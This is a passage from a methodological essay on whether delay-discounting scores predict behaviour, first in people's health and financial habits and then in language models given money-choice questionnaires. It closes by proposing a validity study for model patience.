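Suppose a behavior has 100 independent causes, one of which is patience. If they all matter equally, patience explains 1% of the variance. If patience matters five times as much as each of the others, it explains 5/104, or about 5%. In the body-weight sample, the discount rate explained 5.9% of the variance in smoking, which Chabris and colleagues consider respectable by this standard. But the number 100 is only an illustration, and nobody has counted the causes of smoking, so the model doesn't show how much of the variance patience should explain.

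### Adding behaviors together

Patience pushes every behavior in the same direction, so its effects build up when a researcher adds behaviors together. Across n similar behaviors they total n × a, which contributes n²a² to the variance of the sum. Specific causes don't build up this way. A low cigarette tax has no effect on someone's dental visits, and a person who is unlucky in one respect may be lucky in another. The variances of these causes simply add up to ns². Patience's share of the variance in the sum is therefore:

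n²a²/(n²a² + n²b² + ns²) = a²/(a² + b² + s²/n)

As n grows, s²/n shrinks toward zero. The table shows what happens if patience accounts for 1% of the variance in each behavior, another general trait for 4%, and specific causes for the other 95%.

| Behaviors in the sum | Variance from patience | Variance from the other trait | Variance from specific causes | Patience's share | Correlation with patience |
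|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 3% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 | 7% | 0.26 |
| 36 | 13 | 52 | 34 | 13% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 95 | 17% | 0.41 |

However many behaviors the researcher adds, patience's share never goes above 20%, because the other trait builds up just as fast.

Some general traits push behaviors in opposite directions. In the body-weight sample, women exercised less than men but smoked less too, so the effects of sex partly cancel out when the two behaviors are added together. Chabris and colleagues use this example against the economists Cutler and Glaeser, who noted that health behaviors are only weakly correlated. Cutler and Glaeser assumed that each general trait pushes all the behaviors the same way. Under that assumption, two behaviors that correlate at 0.08 and depend equally on patience can each correlate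 with it at no more than √0.08, or about 0.28.

Chabris and colleagues reject this limit because a trait like sex could mask a stronger common cause. They are right in principle, but sex has only a small effect on the correlation. Being female correlated at 0.10 with lack of exercise and −0.18 with smoking, which lowers the correlation between the two behaviors by about 0.02 (0.10 × 0.18). If patience correlated at 0.50 with both, it would make them correlate at 0.25. Other traits would have to lower this by 0.17 to reach 0.08, which would take about nine traits with the same effect as sex.

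In the body-weight sample, as the model predicts, the discount rate accounted for more of the variance in the sum of the four behaviors (14.6%) than in any single one (2.1% to 7.9%). Depression symptoms also accounted for more of the variance in the sum (8.8%) than in single behaviors (4.4% on average), as any general trait should if it pushes the behaviors in the same direction.

Adding behaviors together hardly improved prediction in the online sample. The discount rate explained an average of 0.8% of the variance in single behaviors and 0.9% of the variance in the sum of all 14. It explained more of the variance in BMI (3.1%) and in paying the credit card in full (5.1%) than in the sum. Adding behaviors helps only if patience is associated with most of them in the expected direction, and in this sample four of the eight health behaviors had the opposite association once the researchers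 held other characteristics constant.

### A check on 36 behaviors

Bartels and colleagues published enough detail to test the averaging argument on a much larger sample. They divided their 36 behaviors into financial, health and personal ones, and averaged the standardized scores in each group to form an index.

Suppose an index contains n standardized behaviors. Their average correlation with patience is m, and their average correlation with each other is c. The covariance of their sum with patience is nm. The variance of the sum is n for the behaviors themselves, plus c for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one behavior with another. The correlation between patience and the index is therefore:

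r = nm/√(n + n(n − 1)c)

For the ten financial behaviors, the correlations with patience add up to 1.29, and the average correlation between behaviors is 0.09:

r = 1.29/√(10 + 90 × 0.09) = 1.29/4.25 ≈ 0.30

The table compares this kind of calculation with the correlations that Bartels and colleagues observed. The last column shows the limit that the correlation would approach if researchers kept adding similar behaviors, which is m/√c. (The calculated correlations and the limits are arithmetic from the published figures, not results that the researchers report.)

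| Index | Behaviors | Average correlation with patience (m) | Average correlation with each other (c) | Calculated index correlation | Observed index correlation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 10 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Health | 15 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Personal prudence | 11 | 0.061 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The formula's predictions are almost exactly right for health and personal prudence and slightly too high for finance. This may be partly because some financial questions, such as those about credit cards and student loans, don't apply to everyone. Averaging therefore explains nearly all of the difference in how well discount rates predict single behaviors and indexes in these data.

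It also shows that measuring more behaviors would add little. Chabris and colleagues expected patience to explain a larger share of the variance if they measured more than four behaviors. For the health behaviors in this later study, adding any number of similar ones would raise the correlation only to 0.22, or about 5% of the variance. The limit is higher for finance, but the financial index, which also includes coupons and mortgages, already has a weaker correlation than its best item, paying the card in full (0.31).

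### Does an index measure one disposition?

Chabris and colleagues conclude that people have a general disposition toward impatience, and that money choices are a useful but noisy measure of it. Bartels and colleagues, however, suggest that combining behaviors may not be justifiable, because the average correlation between behaviors within each of their groups was only 0.07 to 0.09.

The higher correlation for an index doesn't show that the behaviors reflect a single disposition. In the formula, c is in the denominator, so for a given m the index correlation is highest when the behaviors correlate least with one another. In the sample that took cognitive tests, for example, the discount rate accounted for more of the variance in the sum of BMI and lack of exercise (6.9%) than in either alone (5.9% and 1.2%). These figures imply that BMI and lack of exercise correlated at about −0.10, meaning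 that heavier people reported slightly more exercise, so the two hardly look like signs of the same disposition.

Psychologists usually check whether items belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly the expected correlation between two indexes made from different items of the same kind. They often want a value of at least 0.7. From the averages in the table, alpha would be about 0.50 for finance, 0.53 for health and 0.49 for personal prudence. Someone who scores high on one list of ten prudent financial behaviors could easily score below average on another such list.

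Chabris and colleagues looked for a common disposition with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the behaviors that captures the most variation. All the weights were positive in both the body-weight and online samples, as expected if one disposition underlies all the behaviors. But the weighted sum seems to reflect something different in each sample, because exercise had the largest weight of the four behaviors in the body-weight sample and the smallest of the 14 online, where it was almost zero.

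Even similar purchases may depend on different kinds of impatience. The World Economic Forum's *Why patience pays* (2014) reports that the fuel economy of people's cars was associated with short-run impulsiveness, while their use of energy-efficient lighting was associated with long-run patience. It suggests that buying a car involves more impulse than buying a light bulb.

Other general traits are also a problem. Adding behaviors together cancels out influences on a single behavior, such as cigarette taxes, but not traits that affect many behaviors, such as age or financial literacy. If patient people also tend to be older and better with money, an index will magnify those differences along with differences in patience. When Bartels and colleagues held 15 other variables constant, the standardized association with patience was 0.17 for the financial index, 0.10 for health and 0.06 for personal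 prudence.

An index can still be useful for prediction even if it doesn't represent a single disposition. A health insurer pays for the combined effects of smoking, excess weight and missed check-ups, whatever psychological traits cause them. Chabris and colleagues similarly argue that a person's total investment in health matters more than any one decision. Adding standardized scores is a crude way to measure this total, since it counts flossing as much as smoking. But giving smoking ten times the weight of every other health behavior would leave the calculated correlation at about 0.16, if smoking is as closely related to the other behaviors as they are to each other.

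The index doesn't help predict a single behavior. For example, knowing that a customer's patience predicts his average score across ten financial habits doesn't help a bank predict whether he will miss a payment.

### Patience about health

In the model, patience is one trait, but a person might be willing to wait for money and not for food. To measure patience about health, researchers often describe an illness and ask whether a person would accept a worse or longer one if it came later.

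In their review of discounting and health, Story and colleagues report that the psychologist Gretchen Chapman, working with Elstein, found an average correlation of only 0.25 between people's discount rates for money, health and vacations. If each measure had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for measurement noise would raise this to about 0.36.

Differences in value between the money and health outcomes could have weakened the correlations, because people tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. In a later study, Chapman used amounts of money and health that were equally valuable to participants, and compared gains with gains and losses with losses. The correlations were still weak, between 0.06 and 0.28.

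Many people don't discount their health. In the study of flu vaccination that Story and colleagues describe, 85% of participants did not significantly discount a flu-like illness. In most studies, another 3% to 10% of people do the opposite of discounting and prefer to be ill sooner, perhaps because they dread the wait. With so many scores at or near zero, correlations with anything else will usually be low.

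A person's debts and savings may also affect her answers about money but not her answers about illness, because she can't save or borrow a week of good health. The low correlations therefore don't prove that people have a separate kind of patience for health; one or both measures may be poor.

### Patience about food, alcohol and entertainment

Researchers find stronger links between how steeply people discount money and how steeply they discount things they can enjoy right away. The psychologist Amy Odum reanalyzed earlier studies in which the same people made choices about more than one kind of reward. Students who discounted money steeply tended to discount food steeply too. The same was true of smokers with money and cigarettes, and of people dependent on opioids with money and heroin.

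Smokers might take money now because they want to buy cigarettes with it, in which case their choices would be poor evidence of how patient they are in general. In *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking: discounting of monetary and consumable outcomes in current and non-smokers*, Friedel, DeHart and colleagues (2014) therefore also used rewards that people are unlikely to trade for cigarettes. Their 32 smokers and 33 nonsmokers made hypothetical choices about $100 and about $100 worth of their favorite food, alcoholic drink and entertainment. Someone whose favorite food was a $5 hamburger first chose between 10 hamburgers now and 20 in a week. The researchers raised or lowered the number available now after each answer, and used delays of up to 25 years.

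Smokers discounted money, food and entertainment more steeply than nonsmokers. On a scale where 1 means a delayed reward keeps all its value, the gap between the groups averaged 0.22 for money, 0.17 for food and 0.16 for entertainment. The groups did not differ significantly for alcohol. Wanting to buy cigarettes is therefore probably not the only reason smokers take money early.

People who discounted one reward more steeply also tended to discount the others more steeply, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 among nonsmokers and 0.38 to 0.68 among smokers. Friedel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that discounting is partly a trait, even though people discount food more steeply than money.

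That interpretation is reasonable, but the correlations may be too high. Participants answered all four sets of questions in the same format within about 40 minutes, so anyone who misunderstood the task or always chose the immediate option would have looked impatient about everything. The groups were also small. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.41 has a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.7.

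Cheung and colleagues (2020) measured present bias in 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found that it was strong for both food and money. This weakens the argument that money choices can't reveal present bias, but a group average doesn't show whether the same students were biased about both.

### Whether matched questions predict better

If people have separate discount rates for money and health, money choices may predict health behavior poorly because they measure the wrong kind of patience. Suppose patience about health correlates at 0.30 with a healthy behavior, and patience about money is related to that behavior only through its correlation of 0.25 with patience about health. Money choices would then correlate with the behavior at 0.30 × 0.25, or about 0.08, which is close to the typical result. Questions about health should correlate with it about four times as strongly,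 at 0.30.

So far, they have not. Story and colleagues found only four studies that compared health discount rates with health behavior:

| Comparison | Discounting of health | Discounting of money |
|---|---|---|
| Current smokers and people who had never smoked | Slightly steeper in smokers, but not significantly | Significantly steeper in smokers |
| Smokers and nonsmokers | No significant difference | No significant difference |
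| People who had used heroin or cocaine and people who had not | Significantly steeper in users | Significantly steeper in users |
| People who accepted a free flu vaccination and people who did not | Unrelated to acceptance | Related to acceptance |

Health questions did not clearly do better than money questions in any of the four, and they did worse in two. Story and colleagues conclude that discounting of health is probably related to health behavior, but only weakly, and that money choices are the more sensitive measure. This counts against the explanation that researchers have been asking about the wrong thing, but doesn't rule it out, because an imaginary illness may be a poor stand-in for the health effects people consider in real life.

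Choices about food, drugs or sex might predict behavior better than choices about money, since people have experience of wanting these things immediately. In *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024) argue that researchers should use such choices more often. A choice about food is closer to the decisions that lead to obesity than a choice about money is. People also discount these rewards more steeply than money, which Rasmussen and colleagues say gives researchers more variation. But extra variation improves prediction only if it is related to the behavior, and the results of two direct tests are discouraging.

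In *Drinking status but not acute alcohol consumption influences delay discounting*, participants discounted alcohol more steeply than money, and heavier drinkers discounted more steeply overall than lighter drinkers. But the gap between heavier and lighter drinkers was not clearly larger for alcohol than for money. In *Discounting of Hyper-Palatable Food and Money*, Bellitti and Fazzino (2023) asked 296 people to choose between a smaller amount of hyper-palatable food now and a larger amount later. Hyper-palatable foods combine ingredients such as fat, sugar and salt in ways that make them hard to stop eating. Participants' choices were not significantly associated with symptoms of food addiction.

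A matched question may also measure how much a person likes the reward. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a study in which participants rated how tempting they found beer, candy and chips, and discounted the more tempting ones more steeply. If choices about beer predicted drinking better than choices about money did, it might be because people who love beer drink more of it. Choices about beer would still help a clinic identify heavy drinkers, but they would not show that impatience made those people drink.

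Matched questions may be more useful for tracking treatment. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, some treatments change how steeply people discount the reward involved in their health problem without changing how they discount money. A clinic that relied on money choices could miss such a change.

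## Reading discount rates from language-model questionnaires

Researchers have begun giving money-choice tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these models for financial advice and for long projects such as writing software, so it would be useful if a short questionnaire could predict how a model will trade off the present against the future. Researchers can calculate a discount rate from a model's answers as easily as from a person's, but the evidence that discount rates predict behavior is weak and comes from people. By analogy, that evidence can help researchers decide what to check in models, but it doesn't establish that a score is valid for a model.

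### Three models with the same k

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They instructed the Qwen models to answer as each of two personas. One was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other was a 36-year-old heroin user in treatment, modeled on the participants in the original questionnaire study.

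The researchers also tested the Qwen models with a search method. For each question, they fixed the delay and the sum available today, then varied the later sum, up to 20 times the sum today, to find where the answer switched.

| Respondent | k from the questionnaire | Answers that fit this k | Median k from the search | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 0.0025 | 89% | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
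| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% | 0.033 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 0.0016 | 93% | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% | 0.002 | 9 of 27 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% | not tested | |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | not tested | |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | not tested | |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 94% | not tested | |

Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all scored 0.0016, probably because the questionnaire has so few possible scores. This one is the midpoint between two neighboring steps:

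√(0.001 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.0016

Anyone whose k lies between those steps gets this score, whether they value $100 in a year at $52 or $73 today. Each of the three models gave 25 of 27 answers that fit the score, but two models with that result could still disagree on as many as four questions.

The coarse scoring doesn't explain why the scores are so low. They are about an eighth of the figure for the human controls and about a quarter of the median that Chabris and colleagues found among people around Boston and online.

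The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, similar to the doubling in the human study. But with three questions at each step, a single different answer can change a score. With the search method, the same persona lowered the larger model's median k from 0.057 to 0.002.

The two methods also give different estimates of how patient the models are. When Qwen3-8B answers as an ordinary adult, it looks far more patient than the human controls on the questionnaire, but less patient than people addicted to heroin in the search. The search median excludes the 19 questions that had no switching point, so neither figure is a reliable summary.

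Asking the models to reason in writing before answering changed the results again. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B, prompted to answer as the heroin user, chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 questions and produced text about using delay to support its recovery. One of those choices was $54 in 117 days over $54 that day.

### Choices that don't follow the delay or the premium

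Researchers can calculate k from almost any set of answers, including random ones. But k summarizes a respondent's choices only if the respondent chooses to wait more often when the reward for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families needed a larger premium to wait longer. They offered sums of up to $85, with delays of up to 180 days, and varied which option came first. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but the size of the premium it needed depended on whether its reasoning mode was on.

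Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 across the list. When asked the same question repeatedly, Grok-3 and Gemma always gave the same answer, while GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama models gave scattered answers. The researchers also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers by nearly the maximum possible amount, and GPT-4o's answers shifted in the direction opposite to the instruction.

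Such problems also occur in newer and larger models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year investment when it was listed first and when it was listed second.

| Model | Six-month option first | Ten-year option first |
|---|---|---|
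| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

A researcher who always listed the six-month option first would conclude that all five models were patient, but two of them look very impatient when the order is reversed.

Some questions added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month investment could meet. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the investment every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it only about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option came first. The first four models can therefore take a deadline into account, which shows that they understand the question but is not evidence that they are patient.

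### What the human record suggests

Studies of people have validated k as a way to rank respondents, though it usually ranks them poorly. When three models tie at 0.0016, the questionnaire doesn't rank them relative to one another at all. The studies also don't show that a k of 0.0016 corresponds to any particular amount of patience in behavior. A low score is therefore no reason to expect a model to look for the cause of a software fault instead of patching the symptom, or to advise a customer to pay off debt before taking a vacation.

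Reliability has to be tested differently in language models than in people. People who repeat the questionnaire months later have usually forgotten their earlier answers, so agreement between their two scores is evidence of a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues set the Qwen models to pick the most probable word every time, which makes them repeat their answers exactly whether or not they have a stable preference. A better test would reword the questions, reverse the order of the options, change the sums and delays, and sample many answers at the settings people normally use. If the questionnaire is reliable, each model's score should stay about the same across these changes, and scores should still differ between models.

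A single behavior would be a weak test of a model's score, as it is of a person's. Whether a model finishes a programming task, for example, depends on its skill, instructions and tools, and any of these could hide an effect of patience or be mistaken for one. Researchers should measure several behaviors and report all of them, including those the score doesn't predict.

Comparisons between extreme groups also need care. Comparing the two Qwen personas is like comparing heroin users with controls, without anyone in between. The finding that heroin users discount steeply was published in 1999, so a model may have learned it from its training text. Reproducing a published difference is useful for simulating a study, but it doesn't show that k predicts what the model will do.

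### What doesn't carry over

Much of the research on people's money choices concerns debts, savings and emergencies. A model has no bank balance, can't spend the money it is offered and won't be short of cash next week. Its answers are therefore free of several distortions that affect human scores, but we also lose the reason to expect them to reveal a preference. *EconEvals* (2025) partly avoids this problem by asking models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month to five years. The answers are useful evidence of what a model recommends, but they don't measure its own patience.

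A model may also recognize the test. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer, it called the task a classic experiment, mentioned research by the economist David Laibson, and described its answer as a simulation of a likely human response. The model had switched to the later payment at 14 cents the first time it was asked and at 16 cents the second time. Explanations from Qwen and Gemini models also referred to typical human answers.

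Such explanations are weak evidence about how a model arrived at its answer. In one test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, gave a reason, and then answered "later." But if a model does answer as a typical person would, its k is the model's estimate of how people discount. That estimate could be accurate and still be useless for predicting how the model will handle a long task.

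The discount rate k is also different from the discount factor used in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. *Why wait?* (2026) points out that designers mostly choose that factor for computational convenience. Setting it high would not necessarily make the resulting model choose later payments on a questionnaire.

The most basic difference is the population. A correlation between k and smoking describes how people vary, but a researcher studying models has to decide what should vary:

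- **Different models.** This is the natural choice for someone deciding which model to use. But there are few independent ones, because many come from the same companies and learn from similar text. With 30 models, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant.
- **Personas given to one model.** Researchers can create hundreds of these, but a correlation would show only that the model plays a character consistently.
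- **Training runs of one model.** Repeating the training with different data or random settings would show whether a tendency that training produces affects both the questionnaire and other behavior. It is also the most expensive option.

The discount rate k could predict behavior across personas but not across models. In the Danish study of degree choices, the link with patience similarly looked very different across programs than it did across people.

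Differences in ability particularly complicate comparisons between models. A more capable model may be better both at recognizing a good return and at finishing long projects. The measured discount rate, k, would then correlate with patient-looking behavior across models even if patience affected neither.

The models may also be too alike for a questionnaire to predict differences in their behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a choice of tasks and required them to perform the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, and models may be equally alike in how they treat delay.

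### Self-descriptions and behavior

None of the discounting studies tested whether a model's k predicts its behavior in other tasks. The closest evidence comes from research that compares how models answer personality questionnaires with how they behave.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the five main dimensions of personality and on self-regulation, which includes self-control and pursuing goals. The models also completed tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Each model took each test 27 times, with different prompts and settings. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from human research, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the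 largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in the expected direction.

Personas changed the models' questionnaire answers much more than their behavior. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as far more agreeable but gave in to users hardly more often.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did find agreement. The researchers suspected that broad personality questions were the wrong ones to ask, since these predict specific behaviors weakly in people too. They asked 11 models about the task itself, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The correlations below were calculated within each model, across about 54 combinations of prompts and settings, and then averaged across models.

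| Behavior | Questions and task in one conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlation between models' stated intentions and their behavior averaged 0.40 across the three tasks other than implicit bias, about as high as the same correlation in people. On those three tasks, the correlation between answers to broad personality questions and behavior was no higher than 0.07. On the implicit bias task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers.

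Much of this agreement depended on the earlier answers still being in the conversation. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Sycophancy had a correlation of −0.02 between the two kinds of session, so there was no stable behavior for a questionnaire to predict. Personas made the questionnaire answers more stable but did not restore their link with behavior for any of the other nine models.

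These results are some evidence that a questionnaire can predict a model's behavior, at least when it asks about that behavior directly. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire doesn't ask directly about software projects or financial advice. In that respect it resembles the broad personality questions, which predicted almost nothing. But it asks for choices rather than self-descriptions, so only a direct test can show whether it predicts behavior better.

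### A study that could test validity

Such a study could begin with new money questions, using sums and delays that don't appear in published questionnaires. The researchers would ask each question in several wordings, with the two options in both orders, and sample many answers. Some questions would offer the same sum today or later, to identify models that choose to wait even when they gain nothing by it. The researchers would not estimate a discount rate, k, for models whose choices didn't respond sensibly to the delay and the premium for waiting, and they would report how many models they excluded.

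The researchers would then observe each model in separate conversations, with no mention of the money questions:

| Task | Patient behavior | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now for 1 point, or continue for 20 steps to get 2 | Continuing to the end | Recognizing a famous experiment |
| Harvest from a stock that regrows | Leaving enough to regrow | Skill at planning |
| Choose a quick task or a longer, more valuable one, then do it | Choosing the longer task | Being better at that kind of task |
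| Repair faulty software with a limited budget | Finding the cause before making changes | Programming skill |

The points task comes from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), where a model continues by writing that it waits and stops by writing that it eats the marshmallow. Neutral wording would make the famous experiment with children harder for a model to recognize. For the harvesting game, researchers could adapt the method in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates a discount factor from a model's moves. The method allows for random errors and for moves that consider only the next step, which would otherwise make a model that fails to plan look impatient.

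Every task also needs a version in which waiting is a mistake, such as 2 points now or 1 at the end. A model that still waits is choosing "later" out of habit, so its behavior in the ordinary version is weak evidence of patience.

The study should cover two populations, such as 40 models from as many developers as possible and 100 copies of one open model, with each copy trained further on a different mixture of text. Forty models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43, and 100 copies would give the same chance of detecting one of about 0.28. Detecting a correlation of 0.10, which is typical in people, would take about 780 independent models. A correlation that small would be almost no help in choosing between models, so failing to detect it would not be a serious drawback.

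Researchers should set the standard for success before they see the data. A reasonable standard would require scores from different wordings to correlate at 0.7 or more, and k to correlate at 0.3 or more with an index of the behaviors after controlling for general ability. The correlation between k and the index should also hold for models that played no part in designing the tasks, and k should not predict waiting when waiting is a mistake.

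If the score were reliable but did not correlate with the behaviors, that would be evidence against its validity. Among the 100 copies, an observed correlation of zero would make a true correlation above 0.20 unlikely, but among 40 models the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.31. If the score changed with the wording, there would be no stable k to validate. If the score predicted behavior only within the same conversation, the model would probably be following its earlier answers.

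Researchers can also try to change a model's patience directly, which is impossible with people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of a Qwen model and raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 times. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a test of whether a similar change carries over to advice about money and delay. Researchers could make the same change while a model works on the tasks in the table. If its money choices and its behavior both became more patient, and it still refused to wait when waiting was a mistake, that would be good evidence that the choices and the behavior have a common cause. If only the money choices changed, the questionnaire would measure little more than how the model answers questions about money.
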